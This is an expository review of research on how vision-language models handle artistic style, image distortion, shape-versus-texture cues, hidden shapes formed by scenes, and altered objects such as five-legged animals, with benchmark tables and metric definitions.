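Li and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors inside the models. They calculated how strongly the features for each part of the image pointed to a given word at each layer of the language model. The link was strong and concentrated on the right region for objects that were in the image, especially in early layers, but weak and scattered for made-up objects. They think the language model's learned associations between things that usually appear together gradually override the evidence from the image. Their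 method therefore feeds evidence from an early layer back into the final choice of words. This fits with the gain from the style instruction in *BenchLMM*, since in both cases the model can do better with the same image features.

GPT-4o's small loss on sketches computed from photographs may not carry over to drawings by people. A computed sketch keeps the photograph's layout and proportions, which a quick drawing often distorts. *O3SLM* (2025), which presents a model for sketches, describes them as highly variable and abstract. It reports that open models fail on them and that GPT-4o and Gemini have only an initial understanding of them.

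### Newer models, and the effect of clutter

The most recent models are not always most accurate on photographs. *GEB-Bench* (2026) depicts the same abstract structure, or motif, in seven ways, progressing from a bare skeleton through sketches and simple illustrations to a photo-like scene and finally a cluttered photorealistic one. Most of the models it covers, old and new, were least accurate on the cluttered scenes.

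| Model | Sketch | Photo-like scene | Cluttered photorealistic scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.0% | 86.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.7% | 82.7% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.0% | 57.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.3% | 62.7% | 49.3% |

Sketches can be easier for a model than realistic scenes, even if they are less familiar, because they contain little apart from the structure the model has to find. A realistic scene surrounds that structure with irrelevant detail. GPT-5.5 was 8 points better on photo-like scenes than on sketches and lost 12 points only when the scene became cluttered. GPT-5.2 had already lost almost 19 points before the clutter appeared. A change of style can therefore make a task easier or harder, depending on the model and on how much detail the new style adds or removes.

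Paintings with many small figures raise the same problem. *VisualOverload* (2025) asks detailed questions about crowded historical paintings and argues that the questions and details, rather than the painted style, cause the errors. As evidence, it plots three models' accuracy on each painting and finds few paintings with accuracy near zero. This rules out the possibility that the style makes some paintings unintelligible to the models, but the style could still have a moderate effect, because lowering accuracy by ten points on every painting would not produce a cluster near zero either.

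### Distance between embeddings

"Further from a photograph" is so far only an impression. Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, replaced it with a number. They tested four LLaVA models against a reference set of COCO photographs with English questions, which closely resembles the data on which LLaVA had learned to answer questions. They then changed the pictures, the questions or both, in 61 ways:

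- For the 34 synthetic shifts, they blurred the pictures or covered them with frost, at three strengths each, and added typing errors or replaced words in the questions, at two strengths each.
- For the 27 natural shifts, they used a separate collection of more varied pictures and translated the questions into German, Chinese, Korean, Greek, Arabic and Hindi.

Unlike blur and frost, a collection of varied pictures has no natural order of strength, so Oh and colleagues compared the pictures' embeddings with those of the reference photographs. They used the mean distance to divide the pictures into easy, normal and hard groups, with the hard group furthest from the photographs.

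Each model's score was its win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the LLaVA answer to one that GPT-4 itself had written. The judge worked from written descriptions of the pictures, not the pictures themselves. For all four models, the win rate tended to fall as the shift grew, and it fell furthest when picture and question changed together.

This supports the idea that larger shifts cause larger losses, but it is only indirect evidence about style. None of the 61 shifts isolates an artistic style, and only nine change just the picture. The other 52 change the wording or language of the question, so part of the overall trend may come from LLaVA's weakness in languages such as Hindi.

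### Effective mutual information

Oh and colleagues also wanted a measure of loss that needs no judge and allows mathematical guarantees. They began with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an input X (the picture and the question) and an answer Y, it is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y), the entropy of the answers, measures how uncertain they are before one sees the input, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is high when different inputs reliably lead to different answers.

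Its value also depends on the subject. Answers to medical questions use a narrower range of words than answers to everyday questions, so a model could have lower mutual information there without being any worse. To correct for this, Oh and colleagues subtract the mutual information between the inputs and the true answers. Writing Ŷ for the model's answer, they define effective mutual information (EMI) as

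EMI = I(X; Ŷ) − I(X; Y)

The subtraction serves a similar purpose to the one in effective robustness, which removes the part of a score that ordinary accuracy already predicts.

Suppose a model has to name the animal in each picture, and half the pictures show dogs and half show cats. The true answers carry 1 bit of information about the pictures. Suppose also that the model mistakes dogs for cats as often as cats for dogs. If it is right on 90% of the photographs, its answers carry 0.53 bits, so its EMI is −0.47 bits. If it is right on 75% of the drawings, its answers carry 0.19 bits, so its EMI is −0.81 bits. EMI falls by 0.34 bits from photographs to drawings.

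EMI measures how closely answers depend on inputs, not whether they are correct. A model that called every dog a cat and every cat a dog would have an EMI of 0, the same as a perfect model, but an accuracy of 0%. Oh and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that the model's answers are distributed much like the true ones. If the average divergence between the two is at most δ, EMI differs from a standard measure of preference by at most δ + 4.4δ^(1/8). This guarantee is loose, because even a divergence of 0.01 permits a difference of about 2.5, while the total information in the dog-and-cat example is 0.69 in the same units. The assumption is also least likely to hold under a large shift, when the model's answers may no longer resemble the true ones.

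Their main theorem puts a ceiling on the fall in EMI between the reference data and the shifted data. In the simpler of two versions, the right answer to a given input stays the same and so does the relation between pictures and questions. The ceiling is then

fall in EMI ≤ Ĥ × (√D_pictures + √D_questions) + 8Δ^(1/4)

D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of data have the same distribution and grows as they overlap less. The ceiling therefore rises as the pictures or questions differ more from the reference set. It also rises when the possible answers are more uncertain (Ĥ) or when the model's answers as a whole differ more from the true ones (Δ). The general version adds terms for changes in the relation between pictures and questions and for changes in the right answers.

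A model's actual loss may be far below the upper bound. For example, removing the colour from every picture could produce a high D even if every answer stayed correct. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether losses grow with distance.

EMI followed the win rate fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.65 to 0.79 for the synthetic shifts, depending on the model, and 0.46 to 0.72 for the natural ones. The correlation between the fall in EMI and its ceiling was 0.75 for the synthetic shifts and 0.57 for the natural ones. Based on the squared correlations, the ceiling accounts for about 56% of the variation in the fall across synthetic shifts and 32% across natural ones, so it leaves most of the variation between natural shifts unexplained.

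### Visible distortion

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the visual severity of a distortion only weakly predicts the loss it causes. They tested 133 settings, made up of 42 kinds of distortion at three strengths each and seven on-or-off changes, such as turning the picture upside down. Their March 2026 preprint gives detailed results for nine models. The later conference version covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reaches the same conclusion.

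On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, reducing the brightness to a tenth lowered the nine models' average score by 1.6 points. The mildest setting of glass blur, which scrambles fine detail as frosted glass does, lowered it by 8.1 points. The table shows the average loss in percentage points for the Qwen3-VL models.

| Distortion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging by interpolation | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
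| Elastic warping | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Darkening | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is how image encoders divide a picture into patches. Darkening preserves the arrangement of details within each patch, while warping and glass blur disturb it. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

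The finding has some weaknesses as evidence about visible change, because the three strengths are software settings and nobody asked people how distorted the pictures looked. "High" darkening and "low" glass blur are therefore not on a common scale. For glass blur, the only setting listed as changing is the amount of smoothing. More smoothing may hide some of the scrambling, which could explain why the version labelled strongest did the least harm.

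Some changes can also alter the correct answer. Turning an image upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1. If a question asks about the colour of a car, a model that correctly names the inverted colour is marked wrong under the original answer key, so the lost points don't show that it failed to understand the picture.

Within one kind of distortion, severity predicts loss much better. On MMBench, the mean rank correlation between severity and loss was 0.71. Losses of more than 10 points occurred in 2 of 378 combinations of model and distortion at low severity, and in 38 of 378 at high severity.

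The correlation was only 0.34 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, but the models depended less on the pictures there. Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions without the images, and found that seeing the image added 46.7 points to accuracy on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. When accuracy has so little room to fall, small random differences can easily change the expected order. The smallest Qwen3-VL model even did slightly better on average with distorted MMMU-Pro images than with clean ones.

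### Whether the findings conflict

Both studies find that making a given kind of distortion stronger usually makes the loss larger. They seem to disagree about comparisons between different kinds of change, but in those comparisons Oh and colleagues measure how far a picture moves in embedding space, whereas Saxena and colleagues rely on how distorted it is supposed to look.

A slight blur could move an embedding much further than a drastic darkening. If so, both findings would be correct, and losses would depend on how far the embedding moves rather than on how different the image looks to people. The explanation based on patches suggests this. Testing it would require comparing the embedding distance with the loss for each of the 133 settings, which neither study did.

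Even then, distance would probably predict losses from style imperfectly. CLIP's embeddings also record style, so an embedding can move far without changing the label, and a small movement in another direction might turn "dog" into "wolf". Results at one distance may also not hold at another. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that the robustness of neural networks was inconsistent across degrees of shift and that CLIP could be sensitive to very small shifts. A single set of sketches therefore can't show how accuracy changes as drawings become more abstract.

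Li and colleagues' matched images would allow a direct test for style. One could measure how far each cartoon or sketch lies from its photograph in embedding space, ask people how different the two look, and see which measure better predicts the made-up objects. The answer may depend on the model's encoder. LLaVA contains a CLIP encoder, and Oh and colleagues used another version of CLIP to calculate the divergence between sets of pictures, so their measure partly reflects how LLaVA encodes images. It may work less well for a model with a different kind of encoder.

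## Shape: whether models recognise objects by outline or by surface

Most artistic styles change an object's surface but leave its outline roughly intact. People usually call a cat covered in elephant skin a cat, whereas classifiers trained on ImageNet often call it an elephant. This reliance on texture may be one reason such classifiers do badly on sketches, which keep a cat's outline but lose its fur. VLMs follow the outline more often than these classifiers but less often than people. They usually miss a shape that is formed only by how the parts of a scene are arranged.

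### The cue-conflict test

Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced the standard test in 2019. A style-transfer program combines the outline from one photograph with the texture from another to make, for example, an aeroplane with elephant skin. The set has 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, from 16 everyday classes. Researchers leave out the 80 images whose outline and texture come from the same class and use the other 1,200.

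A model can name the shape class, the texture class or something else. Shape bias ignores the answers that match neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a model names the shape class for 600 of the 1,200 images, the texture class for 300 and some other class for the remaining 300. Its shape bias is 600/900, or 67%. Its cue accuracy, the share of answers that match either cue, is 900/1,200, or 75%.

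Shape bias is hard to interpret without cue accuracy. A second model that named the shape class 96 times, the texture class 4 times and a wrong class 1,100 times would have a shape bias of 96% but a cue accuracy of only 8%. Random guessing among the 16 classes would give a shape bias of about 50%, because a guess is as likely to match the outline as the texture.

People have an average shape bias of 96% on these images. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 22%.

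### VLMs between classifiers and people

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the test to a wide range of generative VLMs. When asked "Which option best describes the image?", with the 16 classes listed as lettered options, the models had an average shape bias of 61.6%. The average was 63.9% when the models instead wrote a short description, which a program matched to the nearest class.

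The table shows five models' results on the multiple-choice question. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Model | Shape bias | Cue accuracy | Named the shape | Named the texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 72.3% | 53.3% | 18.9% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 89.3% | 61.0% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1% | 82.3% | 52.8% | 29.6% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.2+ | 61.1% | 90.8% | 55.5% | 35.3% |
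| GPT-4V | 47.9% | 69.8% | 33.4% | 36.3% |

InstructBLIP has the highest shape bias because it rarely named the texture, even though it named the shape less often than either version of InternVL. GPT-4V refused to answer about 10% of the questions, which lowered its cue accuracy but did not affect its shape bias.

When Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 VLMs with the exact image encoders inside them, adding the language model did not consistently raise shape bias, although they stress that most of the VLMs had a higher shape bias than a large CLIP model, which scored about 60%. Shape bias rose in five cases and fell in six, and only four of the changes were statistically significant, two in each direction. Most of the VLMs' advantage over the ResNet-50 therefore seems to come from the contrastively trained encoder.

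The language model affects individual answers. In three VLMs whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, nearly all the probability went to a single option. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable options were the one matching the shape and the one matching the texture in only 17.7% of cases. The encoder's features contain information about both cues, but the final answer usually reflects only one.

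### Steering with a prompt

If the features contain both shape and texture, a different prompt might change which one the model relies on. Gavrikov and colleagues told models to "Identify the primary shape in the image" or to identify the primary texture. They also had a second language model repeatedly write new prompts, with the resulting shape bias and accuracy as feedback.

The largest reported effect was in InternVL-Chat 1.1, whose shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little change in cue accuracy. The neutral question gave 68.3%, so prompts lowered the figure by up to about 19 points but raised it by only about 4. The prompt search used the same images as the final measurement, so the range might be narrower on new images. Telling a model to ignore a misleading surface probably won't help much.

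Instructions have a limited effect on people too. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and name the texture, the participants' shape bias fell only from 96% to about 70%.

### Problems with the images

In a cue-conflict image, the texture covers the background as well as the object, which real fur or skin never does. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) gradually replaced the textured background with white. They then recorded whether each image's embedding was closer to that of an image with the same shape or one with the same texture.

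With the original background, the ResNet-50 embedding was closer to the image with the same shape in only 2% of trials. With a white background, the share rose to slightly more than half, and for CLIP it reached 70–80%. An untrained ResNet-50 also showed a fairly strong preference for shape. Two objects with the same outline in the same position share many pixels, which may have contributed to this preference. When Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, the preference varied more between models but stayed above 50% for all.

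Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that the shape and texture cues in cue-conflict images are not fully separate. They measured how accurately ImageNet models recognised each class from silhouettes and from edge drawings, and compared this with the models' accuracy on cue-conflict images. The shape scores mainly followed accuracy on edge drawings, but they should have followed accuracy on silhouettes too if the style-transfer program had isolated shape. The texture scores also correlated with the shape measures, so the texture cue contained some shape information. A patch of "clock texture", for instance, may still contain recognisable parts of a clock.

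The program does not control how strongly each cue appears either. In one image, elephant texture covers a keyboard so completely that the keyboard's shape is unrecognisable. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures, and used Fleiss' kappa to measure how much they agreed. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People's 96% shape bias may therefore be partly due to their being unable to identify some of the textures.

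Restricting the possible answers can also change measured shape bias a lot. On average, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named the shape class for 4% of the images and the texture class for 21% when all their labels counted. When only the preselected classes counted, the figures were 20% and 30%. Shape bias calculated from these averages rises from 16% to 40% for the same models and images. The lettered options in the VLM test restrict the answers in a similar way.

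### A test with separate cues

Kim and colleagues propose REFINED-BIAS, a set of 6,000 images, as a replacement. Ten of its classes, such as hourglass, are easiest to recognise by shape, and ten others, such as strawberry, by texture. Each image is meant to show only one cue. People agreed much more closely on what these images show, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

The new measure, called sensitivity, uses the position r of the correct label when a model ranks all its labels from most to least likely. For N images it is the average of 1/r:

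sensitivity = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N) / N

Kim and colleagues calculate a model's sensitivity to shape (S) and to texture (T) separately, based on how high it ranks the correct label. A correct label in first place counts 1, in second place 0.5 and in hundredth place 0.01. They define shape preference as S / (S + T). A model with S = T = 0.6 and one with S = T = 0.1 both have a shape preference of 50%, but the separate sensitivities show that the first uses both cues much better.

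The standard ResNet-50's well-known preference for texture disappears on these images, where its texture preference is 49%, compared with 77% on the cue-conflict images. Three OpenCLIP models (open versions of CLIP) all show a statistically significant preference for shape on these images, while only one of them differs significantly from no preference on the cue-conflict images.

REFINED-BIAS improves the images, but it measures how well a model can use shape or texture alone, whereas the older test measures which one the model follows when they conflict. The shape and texture scores also come from different classes, so a difference between them could partly reflect how hard those classes are. Part of the argument for the new test is that it gives the expected results, such as a higher shape preference after training that encourages the use of shape. The human agreement scores are stronger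 evidence because they don't depend on what the researchers expected models to do.

### Shapes formed by a scene

IllusionBench removes the object's own surface altogether. Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, made its images with the image generator Stable Diffusion and an add-on, ControlNet, that forces the picture to follow a given pattern. They supplied a black-and-white shape and a description of a scene, such as an ocean or a medieval village. The generator then arranged the waves or houses so that together they form the shape, much as a cloud can resemble an animal. There are 11 kinds of scene and three sets of shapes:

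- 6,864 images contain one of 16 everyday objects.
- 5,577 images contain the logo of one of 21 brands.
- 20,064 images contain an emoji from one of six broad categories, such as animals.

Sixty people identified the shapes with average accuracies of 95.6% for objects, 97.2% for logos and 96.8% for emojis. Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with model scores, because the participants had seen instructions and worked examples. The figures still show that people can see the shapes.

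The researchers tested 14 generative VLMs, including GPT-4o, Gemini Flash and several versions of LLaVA, using only shapes that each model could name from the plain black-and-white picture. A model scored one point for shape recall if its answer included the correct shape, and another for scene recall if it included the correct scene. It could earn both points, so naming the scene did not count against it, whereas naming the texture does in the cue-conflict test.

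Most models had a shape recall between 10% and 30% on each set. They chose from a list, so guessing would give about 6% for the 16 objects and 17% for the six emoji categories. Some of the emoji scores may therefore be no better than chance. GPT-4o did best on all three sets. Nearly every model recognised the scene more often than the shape.

Showing the models a few solved examples in the prompt did not reliably help. CLIP also did very badly without further training, except on museum scenes, where the shape sometimes appeared as an actual sculpture. Hemmat and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's embeddings of five kinds of scene, but it scored only 22.4% on the other six. CLIP's embeddings therefore seem to contain little easily usable information about these shapes.

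### Later models

Scores for models released in 2025 were not clearly better. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested several models on the object images and told the large generative ones to look for a shape in the background.

| Model | Shape recall |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.5% |
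| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| ResNet-50, developmental training | 36.2% |

The other models named the scene instead in roughly 60% of cases, compared with 20% for the ResNet-50 in the last row. Lu and colleagues imitated the development of human sight by training that network on pictures that started out blurred, with low contrast and little colour, and gradually became normal.

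Developmental training with a larger training set also raised shape bias on cue-conflict images, from 34% to 90% in the version most strongly geared to shape, so a strong shape bias doesn't require training on language. A milder version reached 70% and was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than the standard network (65.0% compared with 63.0%). An intermediate version reached 83% but lost about 4 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

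A strong shape bias on the cue-conflict test does not guarantee success on IllusionBench. One ResNet-50, trained on photographs with altered textures, is among the most shape-biased models on the cue-conflict test, but its shape recall on IllusionBench was only 14.3%. A model that follows the edges of a cat covered in elephant skin can still miss a cat made of separate houses, because recognising the second cat requires combining distant parts of the picture.

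*SemVink* (2025) found the same weakness with 112 generated scenes that contain hidden words or objects. The VLMs it tested failed to find them even when prompted to zoom in or adjust the contrast. People often find such content by squinting or resizing the picture, so a test at one fixed size may put models at a disadvantage.

These results may not apply to the models of late 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on the cluttered scenes in GEB-Bench suggests that newer models can find at least some structures in a busy picture, although the task differs from the one in IllusionBench.

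### Ten properties of ordinary photographs

Cue-conflict images and hidden shapes are artificial. To measure how much unusual shapes matter in ordinary photographs, researchers need to know which photographs contain them. *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) provides these labels for the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. An annotator compared each image with three typical images of its class and marked which of 16 factors made it different, such as pose, colour, shape, texture or a smaller object. Annotators marked pose and background in about 80% of images, so the researchers used the annotators' written explanations to choose one main factor for each image.

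They measured the cost of a factor with an error ratio:

error ratio = error rate on images with the factor / error rate on all images

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the ratio was between 2.02 and 2.11 for the three factors that raised its error rate most, which were texture, occlusion (something blocking the object) and subcategory (an unusual type or breed). The model was therefore wrong on about a third of these images, compared with 16% overall. Shape was also among the harder factors for most models, while pose, pattern and background were among the easier ones.

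Some of the loss may come from wrong labels. Idrissi and colleagues compared ImageNet's labels with corrected ones and found that images with the factors that gave models low accuracy also tended to have less accurate labels. For example, an unusual breed of dog is hard for people to label too.

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, used these annotations to compare 83 CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers. Of the CLIP models, 51 had no further training and 32 were also trained on ImageNet. The study covers the ten factors with enough images: pose, background, pattern, colour, smaller object, larger object, shape, partial view, subcategory and texture.

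For each factor, Tu and colleagues calculated effective robustness by taking a model's accuracy on images with that factor and subtracting the accuracy predicted from its score on all images. A model with a positive value can still lose accuracy on images with that factor.

On ImageNet-X, CLIP models were generally more robust than the other models to six factors: shape, texture, subcategory, colour, and smaller and larger objects. They did about as well as the others on background and worse on pose and partial view. The poses in ImageNet-X are mostly ordinary, such as a dog lying down where the typical images show it standing, and the ImageNet classifiers learned from very similar photographs. This may explain why CLIP did worse on pose here despite its large advantage on ObjectNet, where chairs lie on their sides.

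CLIP models trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes than those trained on OpenAI's data, but less robust to changes in pose and background.

### Fine-tuning and shape bias

On the cue-conflict images, Tu and colleagues found a higher shape bias in CLIP than in the ImageNet classifiers. Model size did not explain the difference, since among models trained on the same 80 million LAION images, a smaller one had a higher shape bias (63%) than a large one (54%). Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, which means training the finished model further on that dataset, reduced its shape bias.

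In a follow-up, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), Tu, Deng and Gedeon examined why fine-tuning lowers shape bias. Standard fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the shape bias of one CLIP model from 57.5% to 40.1% and of another from 47.3% to 34.5%. When the researchers used the same images but kept CLIP's contrastive method of matching images with texts, shape bias fell only to 56.1% and 44.8%, so the ImageNet photographs alone can't explain the drop. Tu and colleagues suggest that matching images with texts helps a model keep relying on shape. Contrastive fine-tuning may also change the encoder less.

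Because shape bias is a ratio, it could fall just because a model has become better at naming textures. Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of ImageNet pictures with altered textures, provides a check because only the original object counts as correct. In seven comparisons, fine-tuning with larger input images lowered both shape bias and accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet. For the largest model, shape bias fell from 51% to 42% and accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet fell from 32% to 28%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 88% to 89%, so a developer who looked only at that score would choose the version worse at recognising objects with unfamiliar surfaces.

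## Altered parts: counting the legs of a five-legged animal

A model can recognise an animal by its outline and still be wrong about one of its parts. When researchers showed leading VLMs pictures of five-legged dogs and other mammals in 2025, the models nearly always said the animals had four legs. The models may have relied on prior knowledge of such animals instead of counting, but they may also be bad at counting or unable to make out the extra leg.

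### Seven kinds of altered pictures

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on altered versions of familiar things. To make the animals, they had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generate a side view of each species and then add a leg. After discarding poor images by hand, they kept 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds. They made small changes to other subjects too, such as adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or removing one piece from a chessboard. They also invented a grid of circles or tally marks in which one cell breaks the pattern.

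All five models answered every question about the unaltered familiar subjects correctly, but their mean accuracy in the altered test was 17.05%. The table's last column gives the share of answers that matched the usual count or, for the grids, the pattern of the surrounding cells.

| Subject | Mean accuracy | Answers matching the expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Animals (legs) | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Game boards (rows and columns) | 2.3% | 93.5% |
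| Logos (stripes, circles and so on) | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags (stars and stripes) | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Patterned grids (marks in one cell) | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Optical illusions (yes or no) | 50.9% | 49.1% |

The illusions raise the mean, because guessing scores 50% on them and half of the pictures are unaltered originals. Without them, mean accuracy is 11.4%. The grид results show that a model's expectations need not come from training. No model can have learned these patterns from the web, yet the models often gave the number that would have fitted the surrounding cells.

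Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Accuracy was 100% on the originals and 25.11% on the altered pictures, well below chance. The right answer was always "yes" for an original and "no" for an altered picture, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered pictures. VLMs tend to answer "yes", which may explain part of the drop.

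Low resolution explains little of the models' poor accuracy, which averaged 15.4% on images 384 pixels across and 18.3% on the same images at 1,152 pixels. The relative size of the altered part may matter more, since the models scored 17.6% on shoe logos but only 0.4% on car badges, which cover much less of the picture.

People can count the legs if they have enough time. In a test with 78 participants, those who saw each picture for two seconds answered correctly for 93.75% of the altered animals. Those who saw it for a fifth of a second answered correctly for only 50%, and 34% of their answers gave the usual number of legs.

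Removing the background raised the models' accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%. Vo and colleagues cut the object out of the photo-like pictures with a segmentation program, and redrew the flags, boards and other diagrams without their usual surroundings. They conclude that the background prompts the models to give the familiar answer. However, isolating the object also marks its location, which could by itself improve accuracy. The share of expected errors fell by 40.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 21.1. About half of the expected errors that disappeared were therefore replaced by other wrong answers, so prior knowledge was probably not the models' only problem.

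### CounterCount

Some of these tasks would be difficult even without misleading expectations. For example, a model could easily lose count of the 19 lines in each direction on a Go board. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses mostly small numbers. Its 554 pairs of pictures cover 379 subjects, including animals, vehicles, buildings, food and flags. One picture in each pair shows the usual number of some part, and the other shows a different number, as in a giraffe with five heads or a gecko with one leg. An image generator made the first picture and then edited it to produce the second. The researchers checked every pair by hand and had the generator redo the failures.

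The main test uses multiple-choice questions such as "How many legs does this parrot have?" The four numbers offered as answers always include the usual count and the count in the altered picture. The test was run on sixteen models with reasoning turned off, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

| | Usual pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority of 25 answers) | 98.9% | 97.5% |
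| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Mean of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |

Sonnet 5 scored highest of all the models on the ordinary pictures but below average on the altered ones. High accuracy on ordinary pictures is weak evidence that a model is counting, because a model that recognises a parrot can answer "two" without looking at its legs. GPT-5.6 Luna also did worse on the altered pictures than Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), the best of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

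The human scores show that the pictures are readable, but the comparison is not quite fair to the models. The human scores are based on majority votes, which hide individual mistakes. If each person were right 80% of the time, a majority of 25 would still almost always be right. Participants also had to pass a trial that contained six altered pictures, so they knew to expect unusual counts.

When the models had to supply the number themselves, mean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 46.8%, a slightly larger drop than in the multiple-choice format. This suggests that their errors did not depend on seeing the usual count among the options.

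### What the wrong answers have in common

On the altered pictures, 39.1% of the models' answers gave the usual count and 11.4% gave some other wrong number. The usual count therefore made up 77% of the errors. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would pick the usual count a third of the time.

Random choice is too low a baseline, though, because people and models that miscount are usually off by one or two. A model that miscounts a dog's five legs might say four or six, so poor counting alone could produce the usual answer of four in about half of such cases. A model that tends to overlook parts would give that answer even more often.

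Pictures with missing parts help to separate these explanations. If a cat has three legs, the usual answer of four is too high, so a model that overlooks parts should rarely give it. But the models gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with parts removed, compared with 22–36% of pictures with parts added. This result is hard to explain by poor counting but would be expected if the models were filling in the missing parts from prior knowledge.

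Counting a leg that isn't visible is often sensible. Many side views of ordinary cats show three legs because the fourth is hidden, and someone asked how many legs the cat has should still say four. Alzahrani and colleagues tried to avoid this ambiguity by keeping the edited area in full view, and people's answers suggest they succeeded. Still, some of the models' errors may come from treating a missing part as a hidden one.

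Weak counting also plays a role. On altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% when there were two of the relevant part to 20% when there were seven or more. Accuracy did not decline this way on unaltered pictures, where knowing the subject is enough to give the right count.

The subject also made a large difference. Accuracy on altered pictures was 20% for insects and similar creatures and 82% for buildings. The models gave the usual count for 73% of the altered creatures but only 9% of the altered buildings. Prior knowledge could explain this gap, since almost every insect has six legs while a cottage can have one chimney or three. But insect legs are also thin and numerous, which could make them harder to count, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prior knowledge.

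### Larger models

The two studies found different effects of model size. In CounterCount, larger models were more accurate on altered pictures and gave the usual count less often in every open-weight family except Gemma-3. Vo and colleagues found that larger models gave the expected wrong answer more often. The share of such answers rose from 53% to 68% between the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and from 59% to 72% between a small and a large version of Pixtral. Vo and colleagues suggest that larger models are more easily misled because they know more.

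Their evidence comes from only two pairs of older models, all with accuracies between 12% and 17%. CounterCount covers more models and has fewer large counts, so its result is the better guide to recent open-weight models. Even the best model in CounterCount got more than a third of the altered pictures wrong, and neither study gives reason to expect that increasing model size alone will solve the problem.

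### Five ways to change the answer

Alzahrani and colleagues made five changes to the question, the picture or the model to find out what causes the errors. The table gives the average effects on altered pictures, in percentage points.

| Change | Models | Gain in accuracy | Fall in usual-count answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic name, such as "animal" for "parrot" | 16 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
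| Warning that counts may be unrealistic | 16 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Reasoning before answering | 4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| More attention to the edited part | 14 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The accuracy gap between usual and altered pictures is 42.1 points, so each change recovers at most about a tenth of it.

Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the word does not seem to trigger the usual answer. The picture is enough to identify a parrot. The language model could still supply "two legs" once it receives features typical of a parrot, so this result doesn't show that the knowledge is stored in the image encoder.

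In the earlier study, adding the subject's name lowered the accuracy of two models by 4.75 points on average, but more than half of that drop came from the chess pieces. Accuracy on animal legs stayed at 0.09%, which was already too low to fall much.

The researchers kept the counted parts sharp and blurred the rest of the picture, so that the legs remained countable but the animal was harder to identify. Counting improved, which suggests that recognising the animal contributes to the error. But the improvement could also have come from the sharp area directing the model to the legs. The blur also can't completely hide what the animal is, since a feathered leg still looks like part of a bird.

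The added instruction warned the models that some images were digitally altered and ended "Count only what you actually see." Mean accuracy still reached only 53.8%. If the models had merely misunderstood the question, for instance by counting legs that might be hidden, the warning should have helped more. People scored about the same with and without the warning, but the trial had already prepared them for odd pictures.

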